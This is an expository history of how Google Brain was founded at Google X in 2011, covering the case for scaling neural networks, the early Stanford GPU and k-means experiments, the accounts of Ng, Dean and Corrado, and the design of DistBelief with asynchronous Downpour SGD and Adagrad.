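# The founding of Google Brain in 2011

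## Neural networks before 2011 and the case for making them larger

Google Brain was Google's deep learning research team. It began in 2011 as a small project at Google X, the company's laboratory for long-shot ideas, and became part of Google DeepMind in April 2023. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, started the project, and Google's Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado joined him as co-founders.

Deep learning means training neural networks with several layers. The founders thought that much larger networks would work much better than the ones researchers were then using. In 2011 few of their colleagues agreed, and there was less published evidence for the idea than its later success might suggest.

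### What a neural network is

A neural network is a program made of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a single unit has to tell daytime photographs from night-time ones, with an output near 1 for day and near 0 for night. It receives the brightness of the top half of the picture, say 0.8, and of the bottom half, say 0.2. If both weights start at 0.5, the output is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, halfway between day and night. The two weights are the unit's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

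Someone has to supply the right answer before the parameters can be adjusted. A photograph with the answer "day" attached is a labelled example, and without the answer it is unlabelled. Here the output should have been 1, so it is 0.5 too low. Gradient descent moves each parameter a little in the direction that shrinks the error, and moves it further if it had more influence on the output. Each weight here changes by the step size times the error times the input. With a step size of 0.5, the first weight rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, to 0.7, and the second by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, to 0.55. The output for the same photograph is now 0.67. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this correction many times, using only a few examples each time.

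Brightness is a feature in this example, meaning a quantity computed from the raw pixels that makes the decision easier, and a person chose it. In a larger network, the first layer of units takes the raw pixels as input, and its outputs are the features that the next layer uses, so training determines the features as well as the final decision. Each unit also passes its sum through a simple curve or threshold, because otherwise a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards, computing how much each parameter in each layer contributed to that error.

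### Why most researchers looked elsewhere

Around 2010, researchers usually built vision and speech systems by designing the features by hand and putting a fairly simple model on top. This was reasonable given how neural networks had performed earlier. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) recalls that they produced impressive results on toy problems but nothing interesting on real ones, and fell from favour in the 1990s. In a talk, *Jeff Dean on Building Intelligent Systems with Large Scale Deep Learning*, he blames a shortage of training data and computing power, which drove people to shallower methods and more hand-engineering.

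Training also came with no guarantee of finding the best solution. Gradient descent reduces a model's error by moving downhill from wherever it starts. For some simple models, such as the linear support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes, the error is shaped like a single bowl, so downhill leads to the best solution. The error of a network with several layers can have many hollows, and gradient descent gives no sign of whether it has stopped in a good one. Researchers also had to choose many settings by trial and error. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, name learning rates, momentum, sparsity penalties and weight decay, and note that searching for good values increases running times dramatically.

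Learning the parameters of a large model could also take weeks on one ordinary processor, according to *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009). This slowness could reduce accuracy too. The paper pointed to language modelling and spelling correction, where simple models had beaten newer and more complex ones because the simple models could process orders of magnitude more text. (Dean co-wrote one of the papers it cited for this.) Raina and colleagues concluded that the complex models should be made faster, although a researcher with limited machine time could reasonably have chosen a simple model instead.

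Ng has recalled that senior friends in the field tried to talk him out of pursuing scale. They told him that the proper work was to invent better network architectures and that simply making networks larger was a bad career move.

### One algorithm for many senses

Part of Ng's confidence came from neuroscience. According to his account in a Wired article, excerpted in The Dish's *Algorithm Intelligence* (2013), early AI researchers mostly held that intelligence comes from thousands of simple agents working together, which Marvin Minsky of MIT called "The Society of Mind". Engineers would therefore have to build separate modules for language, speech, and so on, which looked hopeless. Ng was attracted to the rival theory that human intelligence stems from a single learning algorithm. If that is right, one general method, given enough data, should find the features for both pictures and sound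 without anyone designing them separately.

The evidence came from animals. In 1992 Roe and colleagues reported rerouting signals from a ferret's eyes to its auditory cortex, the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The auditory cortex came to process what the ferret saw. Ng has also cited work in which the brain area for touch learned to process images.

This is a weak argument for building large neural networks. The rewiring results show that a piece of cortex can process different kinds of input, but not that it runs a single algorithm, since it might hold several inborn procedures and switch between them according to the signals that arrive. Brain areas also specialise in much the same places from one person to the next, and to some extent across species, which would not obviously happen if the cortex were a purely general learner. Defenders of the single-algorithm idea can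 point to stranger cases, such as blind people whose visual areas take on echolocation. Even if they are right, the idea is only a reason to look for a general method. It does not show that gradient descent resembles the brain's algorithm, or that a network of any particular size would do what a brain does.

A second argument from the brain concerned data. Ng remembers Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, sketching it on a napkin around 2005. The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> connections, and a person lives for about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds (about 30 years). If every connection stores just one bit, the brain has to take in 10<sup>14</sup> / 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>5</sup> bits per second. No parent supplies labels at that rate, so most of what people know must come from unlabelled experience. Ng calls the argument crude, since it assumes that every connection holds separate, learned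 information and ignores whatever the genes supply. But it persuaded him to focus on learning from unlabelled data. He now thinks he was right to emphasize scale, but that unlabelled data was the wrong emphasis for the time.

### What the Stanford experiments measured

Both Stanford papers belong to that programme. Raina and colleagues worked mainly on deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time. The published examples they found had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, and they wanted networks with 100 million.

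They used a graphics processor, or GPU, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Their card had 240 small cores and one gigabyte of memory. The main difficulty was moving data on and off the card. When they multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the arithmetic took 0.5% of the time and the transfers took the rest. So they kept all the parameters on the card throughout training and transferred the examples in large batches.

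They then timed the card against an ordinary two-core processor on a million training examples. The GPU was 12.9 times faster for a small layer and 72.6 times faster for the largest, which had 45 million parameters, cutting nearly 35 hours to 29 minutes. People usually cite the 72.6 figure, but it applies to layers in which every unit connects to every input. The gain was only about tenfold for networks in which each unit received input from one of many overlapping patches of a larger image, because the work was split into many small matrices. They used this overlapping-patch design to build a four-layer network with 96 million parameters. They estimated that the GPU cut the training time for a network of about this size from several weeks to around a day.

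All of these are measurements of time. Raina and colleagues did not test whether the network with 100 million parameters recognised anything better than one with 3 million. They said only that larger models "might produce very significant performance benefits".

Coates and colleagues measured accuracy mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Their system took random patches from the images, six pixels by six in the final version, and learned a set of features from them without using labels. It applied those features at every position in each image and added up the results over each quarter of the image. It then used the labels to train a linear classifier on these totals. They tried four ways of learning the features and varied the number of features from 100 to 1,600. Accuracy generally rose with the number of features for all four methods.

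The best method was also about the simplest. K-means clustering sorts the patches into groups and keeps the average patch of each group. Feature *k* of a new patch is then max(0, *μ* − *z<sub>k</sub>*), where *z<sub>k</sub>* is its distance from average patch *k* and *μ* is its mean distance from all of them. A patch scores on the features it is unusually close to and gets zero on the others, roughly half. Some of the CIFAR-10 results that Coates and colleagues list, including earlier ones by other groups:

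| Method | Layers of learned features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0 | 37.3% |
| Mean-covariance RBM | 3 | 71.0% |
| Sparse auto-encoder, 1,600 features | 1 | 73.4% |
| K-means, 1,600 features | 1 | 77.9% |
| Convolutional deep belief network | 2 | 78.9% |
| K-means, 4,000 features | 1 | 79.6% |

The result in the last line was a record at the time. Coates and colleagues achieved it by adding more features to the system that had scored 77.9%.

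Other ways of making the system bigger did not help. Patches of 12 pixels did no better than patches of 6 or 8, and sometimes worse. On STL-10, which has only 100 labelled training images per category, the 1,600-feature system reached just 51.5% accuracy. Coates and colleagues concluded that their method works best when labelled data are plentiful.

In December 2010, the Peekaboo Vision blog post *NIPS 2010* nicknamed the paper "The Deep Learning Killer". The nickname was fair, since one wide layer, trained by a decades-old clustering method, had beaten networks with two and three layers. The result supported using more features and, if anything, counted against adding more layers. Coates and Ng restored some of the case for depth in a follow-up, *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*, which reached 82.0% on CIFAR-10 with several layers. They also pointed out that the number of parameters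 can grow with the square of the number of features, because doubling the width of two neighbouring layers quadruples the possible connections between them.

### Dean's undergraduate thesis

Dean had come to the same belief two decades earlier, without experiments of this kind. In 1990, as an undergraduate, he wrote an honours thesis on training neural networks in parallel, under Vipin Kumar, according to the University of Minnesota's *Silicon Valley ‘Rock Star’ and CS&E Alumnus Jeff Dean Makes Cover*. The eight-page thesis compared two ways of dividing the work, according to Synced's *Jeff Dean’s 1990 Senior Thesis Is Better Than Yours* (2018). In one, every processor holds the whole network and takes a share of the training examples. In the other, each processor holds some of the network's units, and the examples pass through the processors. Splitting up the examples gave a better speed-up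 as the network and the data grew.

At about the same time, Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues were also trying this, training networks on a machine with some 65,000 very simple processors (*An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*). Despite these efforts, neural networks went out of fashion.

In an interview for Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Dean said that his department's 32-processor computer allowed a slightly more interesting model but could not solve real problems. In the 2022 essay, he gave the number of processors as 64 and wrote that networks needed about a million times more computing power than the machines of 1990 offered. In the talk, he put the shortfall at a hundred thousand times. Neither shortfall figure is a measurement, but by either one he was right that networks needed more computing power and underestimated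 how much by a factor of thousands.

He credits Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of chips, with closing the gap from about 2008. But doubling every 18 months from 1990 to 2011 gives a factor of only about 16,000, so the rest of the millionfold increase has to come from using many chips at once. That was Dean's speciality at Google, and by his account he revived both schemes from the thesis when he began work on neural networks there in late 2011.

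### How far the evidence reached

Ng has said that a chart by Adam Coates, which showed accuracy rising as models grew, made him confident enough to propose the project to Google. Dean, Corrado and colleagues began from the same premise in their later paper on DistBelief, the team's training software. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* states that training large models "can dramatically improve performance".

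This was well supported for models of the size that Coates and colleagues tested. Four different learning methods had improved with more features, so the effect was unlikely to be a quirk of one of them. But 4,000 features, each with 6 × 6 pixels in three colours, come to only 432,000 learned parameters. The Google team was aiming for billions, thousands of times as many, in deep networks trained by gradient descent. Coates and colleagues had got their best results with a single layer and a method that does not use gradient descent. Gains were also getting harder to achieve, and the last 1.7 points of accuracy had taken two and a half times as many features. Accuracy could easily have stopped improving well before a billion parameters, for lack of labelled data or for some reason not yet known.

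Small experiments could also have understated the gains. *Building High Level Features* (Le et al., 2012), the Google team's first image paper, argued that researchers had been shrinking their data and models to make training practical, and that this kept networks from learning high-level features. If so, experiments on pictures 32 pixels wide could not show what a large network would do with bigger ones. That was a good reason to run the large experiment, but it was not evidence of how the experiment would turn out.

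Google already had thousands of machines, so a trial would cost little compared with what the company might gain, and the Stanford results were enough to justify one. It was less clear what result would have counted against the idea, because supporters could have explained a failure in 2011 by saying that the networks needed still more computing power. Dean had been convinced in 1990 that more computing power was all they needed, and when they kept failing he decided, correctly, that they had needed far more.

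## How the project began at Google X

Ng was teaching at Stanford and consulting for Google when he proposed the project, Lewis-Kraus reports in *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), a New York Times Magazine article. Ng had Adam Coates's chart to show people, and he has recalled pitching the project with Sebastian Thrun, another Stanford computer scientist.

Thrun was a useful ally because he ran Google X. Astro Teller, who runs the lab now, explained how Thrun got that job in *The Moonshot Mindset with Adam Savage and Sergey Brin* (2026), an episode of the lab's podcast. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wanted one part of the company to look for new problems while everyone else worked on the current ones. Thrun had just started the self-driving car project, which didn't fit into any existing part of the company, so they asked him to co-found a lab. Teller joined as his "first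 mate" and took over about two years later, when Thrun left to start the online-education company Udacity.

In *The Moonshot Factory Operating Manual*, Teller (2016) dates the lab's start to 2010 and gives three tests for a project. It must tackle a problem that affects millions or billions of people, use a technology that sounds like science fiction, and have some hope of being achieved in 5 to 10 years. Ng's idea fits the first test awkwardly because he was offering a general method, with no single problem in mind. But the lab developed these rules over the years, and in early 2011 it was only about a year old. Thrun's support may have mattered more than any test.

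The project was first called Project Marvin. Lewis-Kraus traces the name to Marvin Minsky, which would be a little odd, because Ng had turned away from Minsky's theory of intelligence as thousands of separate agents. infonews.ca's *Andrew Ng hates paranoid androids, and other fun facts* suggests it came from Marvin, the miserable robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. That is only the writer's guess, but Ng did dislike the association with "this very depressed robot", and says he changed the name to Google Brain for that reason. In Lewis-Kraus's version, Google engineers had started calling it that by late spring 2011. The new name suggested a comparison with real brains, which Ng did not much like either. Markoff (2012), in *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, quotes him calling the analogy between the network's parameters and synapses "loose and frankly awful".

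### The meeting in the kitchen

One day in early 2011, according to Lewis-Kraus, Dean ran into Ng in one of Google's "microkitchens", or break rooms. Ng told him about Project Marvin, which Ng had recently helped set up with Google X's money. The project already had some promising results. Dean had written his undergraduate thesis on neural networks and was interested enough to offer his "20 percent" time, the part of the week that Google expected employees to spend on something outside their main job.

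Dean has told the story a little differently. Tonuno's *Jeff Dean* gives a machine-made summary of an interview that Dean recorded with Teller for the lab's podcast in 2025. According to the summary, Dean had been working on Spanner, a system for storing data consistently across Google's data centres, and was wondering what to do next as it became stable. Ng, who spent one day a week at Google X, mentioned that his students were making progress with neural networks on speech and vision. Dean replied that they should train really large ones, and the project grew out of that conversation.

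Dean either joined a project or helped to start one, depending on the account. Lewis-Kraus is probably right that something already existed. Quoc Le, then one of Ng's doctoral students, remembers Ng telling him in 2010 or 2011 that he was creating a project at Google to make deep learning a hundred or a thousand times bigger. Ng therefore wanted to train very large networks before the team did, even if Dean had separately wanted to since 1990. But Dean's version of where the promising results came from is more believable, because a new project whose leader came in once a week had not had much time to produce any, whereas Ng's students at Stanford had been working on deep learning for years.

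Dean contributed a practical way to reach that size. Ng's students had been using GPUs, and Dean suggested spreading the training of one network across the machines in Google's data centres. Ng has praised him for this, in Tonuno's summary. The students knew that larger networks did better, but they had nobody who could split a problem too big for one computer across thousands, a skill that universities rarely teach. Dean had also been at Google since 1999 and had worked on the core software beneath nearly everything important it did, which probably helped when a part-time project needed machines.

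Dean suggested bringing in Corrado, a Google colleague with a background in neuroscience. Corrado had encountered neural networks only briefly in graduate school, as part of the field's history, and he joked to Lewis-Kraus that it was lucky he had been listening. His part in the early work is less well described than Ng's or Dean's, but he co-authored the team's papers on its software and its image experiment.

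Le joined next, as the project's first intern. He needed little persuading because he had found that only more data and more computing made a big difference to the networks he trained. He became lead author of the image paper, and AI Frontiers counts him as a fourth co-founder. But X calls Ng simply "the founder" in its description of The Moonshot Podcast's *Deep Dive* (2025), an interview with him. The usual list of founders, Ng, Dean and Corrado, seems fair because Ng had the idea and the sponsor, Dean worked out how to build it, and both Dean and Corrado had signed up before Le arrived. The project was still very small. Ng was there one day a week and Dean gave a fifth of his time, so its two most senior people worked on it for about two days a week between them.

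### Early 2011, late 2011 or 2012

The accounts differ on when these events happened. TeamDay's *A 15-Year Whirlwind Tour of How Modern AI Models Came to Be* (2025), a third-party summary of a talk Dean gave in November 2025, puts the kitchen meeting as late as 2012.

| Account | Date of account | Event | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markoff | June 2012 | Work begins inside Google X | "several years ago" |
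| Lewis-Kraus | December 2016 | Dean meets Ng in the kitchen | Early 2011 |
| Lewis-Kraus | December 2016 | Le arrives | Late spring 2011 |
| TeamDay, on Dean's talk | November 2025 | Dean meets Ng in the kitchen | 2012 |
| Dean, to Latent Space | February 2026 | Dean starts on neural networks at Google | Late 2011 |

The 2012 date cannot be right, because the team posted its image paper online in December 2011 and had trained a network on 16,000 processor cores by then. Either Dean misspoke or the person summarising him made a mistake.

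Markoff was writing closest to the events, but he dates the start of work at Google X to several years before June 2012, which is too early because Google X opened in 2010. He may have been including Ng's earlier research at Stanford.

The late 2011 date is harder to dismiss because it comes from Dean, in a transcript. But if he had done nothing on neural networks before, say, October, the team would have had under three months to write the software, train the network, study what it had learned and write the paper. Le's memory also counts against that date. He thinks he arrived around April 2011, slightly earlier than Lewis-Kraus reports, and Lewis-Kraus says Dean and Corrado were already there when Le arrived. Dean may have meant when neural networks went from his 20 percent project to his main work. This would fit with Spanner winding down, but it is a guess.

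Early 2011 is the best date for the meeting, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Lewis-Kraus wrote more than five years later and had interviewed the people involved, so his date probably also comes from their memories.

### What Google X provided

Lewis-Kraus says that Google X funded the project but doesn't give an amount. Much of what the project needed came from elsewhere in the company. Dean worked on it under a policy that applied to all employees, the project used data centres that existed to run Google's products, and the pictures for the first big experiment came from YouTube.

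MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014) describes a system that Coates's team at Stanford built from graphics chips in 2013. It roughly matched Google's system for $20,000, a fiftieth of the cost, so Google's must have cost about $1 million. It is unclear whether the lab paid for any of its computers or borrowed machines that Google already owned.

The lab also gave Ng a place where failure was normal. Friends in the field had advised him against the idea, and an ordinary product team would have wanted some assurance that it would work. Teller says that 99% of what the lab tries is not a major opportunity, and that it has started and dropped about 2,000 ideas in 16 years. A few people working part-time on neural networks were a small risk by that standard. Google X contributed less than Google's machines and Dean's engineering did, but its contribution came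 first, and without it Ng might have had no project to tell Dean about.

### Leaving Google X

The project soon left Google X. In June 2012, Google scientists told Markoff that it had already moved to the division that housed the search business, but *Brain*, X's own short history of the project, says the team "graduated" to Google in late 2012.

Markoff is more likely to be right, since he could not have reported a move that was still months away. X wrote its history years later and was careless in places. It says the team joined "Google AI", a name Google adopted only later, and fed the network pictures of cats, when the pictures were random frames from YouTube videos. The two dates could both be correct if the people moved by June and the formal transfer followed. Markoff's date would mean the project spent at most about a year and a half at Google X.

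The move made sense because Google X existed to find new problems, while the uses Google's scientists mentioned to Markoff were image search, speech recognition and translation, which Google already worked on. A team hoping to improve those products was better off near the people who ran them.

Ng also left, but exactly when is unclear. In June 2012, Markoff still named him as joint leader with Dean. Ng co-founded Coursera, another online-education company, that year, and in May 2014 the Chinese search company Baidu hired him to head its research. By 2016, Lewis-Kraus was describing Dean as the team's de facto head.

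Geoffrey Hinton, whose napkin sketch had helped convince Ng to work on unlabelled data, spent the summer of 2012 with the team as an intern. He was 64 and had been a professor for decades. Ng thinks Hinton was the third intern he recruited to the project. In 2011 Google's whole effort in the field had been a few people working part-time, but by March 2013, according to History of Information, Google had hired Hinton and bought his company, DNNresearch. The company consisted of Hinton and two of his students. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (The New Yorker, 2023) gives the price as $44 million.

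### What the project was worth to Google

By early 2015 Google X had spent a lot of money and had little to sell. Google had put its Glass headset on hold as a consumer product, the lab's internet balloons kept crashing, and its driverless cars were years from production. The New York Times asked Astro Teller about the lab's responsibility to Google's bottom line, and then whether any of its products had delivered yet. He answered that Google Brain alone was producing value "comparable to the total costs of Google X", according to Uberbin's *Astro Teller y el ROI de Google X*, which reproduces the exchange.

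Business Insider India's *CRITICS BE DAMNED* (2015) reported this as Google saying that its moonshots make money, but Teller spoke of value, not revenue or profit, and gave no figure or time period. As head of the lab, he also had an incentive to choose a generous estimate when asked whether it justified its cost. Still, his claim is plausible. According to Tonuno's summary, the team worked with Google's search and advertising groups, and even a small improvement in businesses that large is worth a great deal.

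Google X's share of the credit is much less clear. Microsoft researchers had shown in 2011 that the same techniques worked for speech, as Markoff noted. Baidu added deep learning to its voice search in November 2012, four months after opening a deep learning lab, and cut recognition errors by a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review. Google would almost certainly have done something similar within a year or two even if Ng had not made his pitch. X can fairly claim a head start and the beginnings of a strong team. Those may have been worth more than everything else X did, but they were worth far less than all Google's later work with neural networks. X's history nonetheless lists Google Translate among the products that Brain's technology powers. Translate switched to neural networks only in November 2016, more than four years after Brain left X.

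In the 2026 podcast episode, Brin called Google Brain the most important project to come out of X. The AI boom since 2011 might explain why he chose it over the self-driving cars. Brin, a founder of Google, had helped create X and was talking to its head on the lab's own podcast, so he could be expected to praise the lab, but loyalty to X doesn't explain his choice among its projects.

Recollections and press reports are enough to establish who took part, that the work began in 2011 and that Google X was the first sponsor. They are poor evidence about money and who had which ideas. If Ng wrote a proposal, it would show whether he was already planning to use Google's data centres before he met Dean. The revision history of the team's software would show the day Dean first worked on it, and the lab's accounts would show what it spent. Teller's estimate presumably rests on a calculation made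 inside Google, which outsiders can't judge without seeing what was counted.

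## DistBelief, the system that trained one network on many machines

Dean's plan to spread one network across Google's data centres required new software. The team wrote it in 2011 and called it DistBelief, a pun on "distributed" and "disbelief". In a talk to students, transcribed as *Stanford AI Club* (2025), Dean said they chose the name partly because people didn't believe the system would work.

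The team published the system's design and speed measurements in 2012. This published record is firmer evidence than memories of a kitchen conversation, but the team was measuring its own system.

### Why MapReduce and single GPUs fell short

Google already had a tool for using thousands of machines at once, MapReduce, which Dean had designed with his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat. It divides the data among many machines, processes each share separately and combines the results. This works well for counting the words on a billion web pages, which takes one pass. SGD, by contrast, makes a long series of small corrections, each starting from the parameters left by the previous one. Dean and colleagues concluded that MapReduce was ill-suited to this repetition.

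*TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham and colleagues, 2016), a paper on the software that later replaced DistBelief, explains the difficulty more fully. Systems like MapReduce recover from a broken machine by rerunning its share of the work, which is safe only if the input hasn't changed. A network's parameters change constantly, so each correction has to run as a separate, slow job. The paper mentions one such system that took 20 seconds to send out the parameters and collect corrections from just five machines.

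GPUs were the other obvious choice, and Ng's students were already using them. But a GPU of the time typically had less than 6 gigabytes of memory, and the largest network in the DistBelief paper had 1.7 billion parameters, which take up 6.8 gigabytes at the usual four bytes each. When a network didn't fit in its memory, a GPU lost most of its advantage. Dean and colleagues accepted that shrinking the network or the data to fit worked for speech, but found it less attractive for large images.

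### Splitting one network across machines

Model parallelism, which Dean had already tried in his thesis, divides a single copy of a network among several machines. The user decides which units go on which machine. DistBelief then runs each machine's share on all of that machine's processor cores, and sends a unit's output to another machine whenever a unit there takes it as input.

How well this works depends on how the units connect. The team's speech network had 42 million parameters, and every unit received input from all the units in the layer below. Most layers had 2,560 units. If eight machines share such a layer equally, each computes 320 outputs and has to collect the other 2,240 from the other seven before it can start on the next layer. In the image network, each filtering unit took input only from a 10 by 10 patch of the layer below, so machines handling neighbouring parts of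 the picture had to exchange only the outputs near the border.

Dean and colleagues measured how long each network took to process one small batch of examples. The speech network ran fastest on 8 machines, at 2.2 times its speed on one. Adding more machines slowed it down, because the extra communication took more time than the extra processors saved. With 8 machines, each contributed 2.2 / 8, or about 28%, of what it could do alone.

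The image network with 1.7 billion parameters had a much bigger gain, running more than 12 times faster on 81 machines than on one. At that speed, training that would take twelve days on one machine takes about one day. But each of the 81 machines contributed only about 15% (12/81) of what it could do alone. According to the paper, such losses usually occurred because many machines were idle until the slowest one finished.

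### Running many copies at once

Even on 81 machines, a single copy of a network has to work through its data one batch after another. DistBelief therefore also used data parallelism, the other scheme from Dean's thesis, and ran several complete copies, called model replicas, on different parts of the data. The replicas share their parameters through a parameter server, which is a group of machines called shards. With ten shards, each holds a tenth of the parameters and applies the corrections to that tenth, so no single machine has to store or send all the parameters.

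Dean and colleagues called their main training method Downpour SGD. Each replica repeats three steps:

1. It fetches the current parameters. Each machine in the replica contacts only the shards that hold the parameters for its own piece of the network.
2. It computes a gradient from a small batch of its data. The gradient gives the direction and relative size of the correction for each parameter.
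3. It pushes the gradient to the parameter server, which updates each parameter as *w*′ = *w* − *η*Δ*w*, where Δ*w* is the gradient and *η* the step size, or learning rate.

The replica then starts again without waiting for the others, which makes the method asynchronous. Replicas can reduce communication by fetching and pushing only every few steps and updating their own copies in between, but in the published experiments they fetched and pushed at every step.

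Asynchronous training copes well with unreliable machines. If one breaks, its replica stops and the rest carry on, whereas a synchronous system would make every replica wait. But other replicas change the parameters while a replica is computing, so its correction is out of date when it arrives. The shards also run independently, so a replica can fetch some parameters that include the latest corrections and some that do not. In the Stanford talk, Dean called the procedure "completely mathematically wrong" and said it made a lot of people nervous. According to the 2012 paper, there was little theory to show that the procedure was safe for deep networks.

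The team also built an alternative to Downpour called Sandblaster L-BFGS. L-BFGS uses a history of earlier gradients to choose better steps, and it computes each step from a large batch of examples. In Sandblaster, a coordinator divides the batch into small portions and gives each replica a new one when it finishes the last, so faster replicas do more of the work. Near the end of a batch, it assigns each unfinished portion to several replicas and uses whichever result arrives first, a technique borrowed from MapReduce. The coordinator sends short commands, such as "multiply" or "add", to the shards that hold the parameters, and never handles the parameters itself. Sandblaster needed less communication than Downpour, but it was slower, except perhaps with an extremely large number of cores, such as the 30,000 that Dean and colleagues suggested.

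### What out-of-date corrections can do

A network with one parameter, *w*, is enough to show the danger. Suppose the error is *w*²/2, which is smallest at *w* = 0 and has gradient *w*. Training starts at *w* = 10 with a learning rate of 0.4.

If the corrections happen one after another, each removes 40% of what is left, and after five of them *w* is down to 0.78. But if five replicas all read *w* = 10 at the same moment, each computes a gradient of 10, and the parameter server subtracts 0.4 × 10 = 4 five times. This takes *w* from 10 to −10, which is no better than where it started. If all five replicas then read −10, the next round takes *w* back to 10, and training makes no progress.

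Dean and colleagues reduced this problem with Adagrad, an existing method that gives each parameter its own learning rate. For parameter *i* at its *K*th correction, the rate is

*η<sub>i,K</sub>* = *γ* / √(Δ*w<sub>i,1</sub>*² + Δ*w<sub>i,2</sub>*² + … + Δ*w<sub>i,K</sub>*²)

where *γ* is a constant and the sum covers every gradient so far for that parameter. A parameter that has received many large gradients gets smaller steps. Each shard can work this out alone, because it needs only the gradients for the parameters it holds.

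With *γ* = 4, the first rate in the example is 4 / √100 = 0.4, as before. The second is 4 / √200 = 0.28, and the fifth is 4 / √500 = 0.18. The same five out-of-date gradients now leave *w* near −2.9:

| Corrections applied | One after another, rate 0.4 | Five replicas, rate 0.4 | Five replicas, Adagrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 2.2 | −2 | 0.9 |
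| 4 | 1.3 | −6 | −1.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | −10 | −2.9 |

Adagrad still overshoots, but a second round, with all five replicas reading −2.9, brings *w* to about −0.4.

Dean and colleagues conjectured that Adagrad worked so well because it stabilized the most volatile parameters during asynchronous corrections. The example illustrates that idea but does not prove it, because it has only one parameter, a bowl-shaped error and five replicas with the worst possible timing. A fixed learning rate of 0.2 would have done even better, reaching exactly zero. But in a real network, nobody knows the right rate in advance, and millions of parameters that may need different rates would all have to share a fixed one.

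As a second precaution, the team began training with a single replica and added the others later. They reported that the two measures together had "virtually eliminated stability concerns".

### The race against a GPU

The paper's best-known speed claim is that a cluster trained the speech network in less than a tenth of the time a GPU took to reach the same accuracy. The network had to assign each snippet of sound to one of about 8,000 categories, so a random guess would be right roughly 0.01% of the time. Dean and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach 16% accuracy, a threshold they admitted was arbitrary.

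The fastest method was Downpour SGD with Adagrad and 200 replicas, followed by Sandblaster with 2,000 replicas. Both easily beat the GPU, but there was only one GPU, and the stated aim was to get the best accuracy in the least time "regardless of resource requirements". The results show that Google could train faster by using more machines, which was useful to know because nobody could be sure that out-of-date corrections would work at all. To show that ordinary processors were better value than GPUs, Dean and colleagues would have had to spend the same amount of money on each.

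The comparison among methods that ran on ordinary processors was fairer. "Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks" plotted training time against the number of machines and cores, and Downpour with Adagrad was the fastest for any given number of either. With a fixed learning rate, Downpour often failed to reach 16% accuracy before the deadline.

The claims about size are less consistent. On the conference's website, the abstract by Dean and colleagues describes a network 100 times larger than any in the literature, but the abstract on Google's site and the paper itself both give 30 times. Even 30 may be too high, because Ng's own group had described a network with 96 million parameters in 2009, and 1.7 billion is only about 18 times that, though still a big jump. Perhaps the team left the earlier network out of the comparison because the 2009 paper was mostly about training speed.

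### Whether Google needed so many machines

A year later, a group that included Ng used much cheaper hardware to train a network with 1.8 billion parameters, closely modelled on Google's first image network (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*). Google had used 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. The group used 3 machines with four GPUs each, and training took a couple of days.

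They got around the memory limit by splitting the network over several GPUs, which made communication the main problem. By their estimate, a GPU could compute a gradient for 250 million parameters in milliseconds per image, but copying those parameters, a gigabyte of data, to another machine over ordinary Ethernet would take at least 8 seconds. They used Infiniband instead, which can carry the same data in about a seventh of a second. They relied entirely on model parallelism, with all the GPUs working on the same batch at the same time, so no correction was out of date.

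The $20,000 price of the GPU system, a fiftieth of the cost of Google's system, is probably for this three-machine version. The Register (2013) gave it as the price of a larger cluster of 16 servers, but then each server, with two processors, four GPUs and an Infiniband adapter, would have cost only $1,250.

The criticism that Google wasted its machines is right about the hardware but somewhat unfair to the team, because Google's data centres in 2011 had many ordinary processors and no GPUs, according to Dean's talk. The GPU system also took a lot of specialist work. The Stanford group's early code for the main calculation ran at less than a third of the card's potential speed, and they had to change the network's structure slightly to fix this. Other Google teams could readily use DistBelief, and Dean says on his Google research page, *Jeffrey Dean*, that hundreds of projects did. DistBelief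 was a sensible way to start for a company that already owned the machines, but there were other ways to train large networks, and most researchers could not have taken this approach.

Coates and colleagues then trained a network with 11.2 billion parameters in about three days, using all 16 servers. It performed slightly worse than the smaller one. In each network, they looked for the single unit that best separated pictures of faces from other pictures. The best unit was right 88.2% of the time in the smaller network and 86.5% in the larger one, while guessing would score 64.7%. The larger network also did worse on cats and upper bodies. Adding parameters did not by itself improve the results, and the group thought that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

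### Why Google went back to waiting

Google researchers later argued against asynchronous training. In *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2016) measured how out of date the gradients were when 40 machines trained an 18-layer image network. The parameters had changed an average of about 15 times by the time a gradient for the top layer arrived, and 39 times by the time one for the bottom layer did. The bottom layer's gradients were the most out of date because a replica uses that layer's parameters first, on the way up through the network, and computes its gradients last, on the way back down.

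To measure how old gradients affect accuracy, they deliberately used them to train a small network to read handwritten digits. Its error rate rose from 0.36% to 0.47% when gradients were 20 steps old on average, and to 0.79% at 50 steps. Beyond about 15 steps, training also became unstable and sometimes failed completely. If 200 replicas run at similar speeds, as in DistBelief's fastest speech experiment, each gradient will be roughly 200 steps old. Adagrad presumably prevented much of the damage, but Dean and colleagues never compared Downpour with synchronous SGD on the same number of replicas, so they could not tell how much accuracy they were losing.

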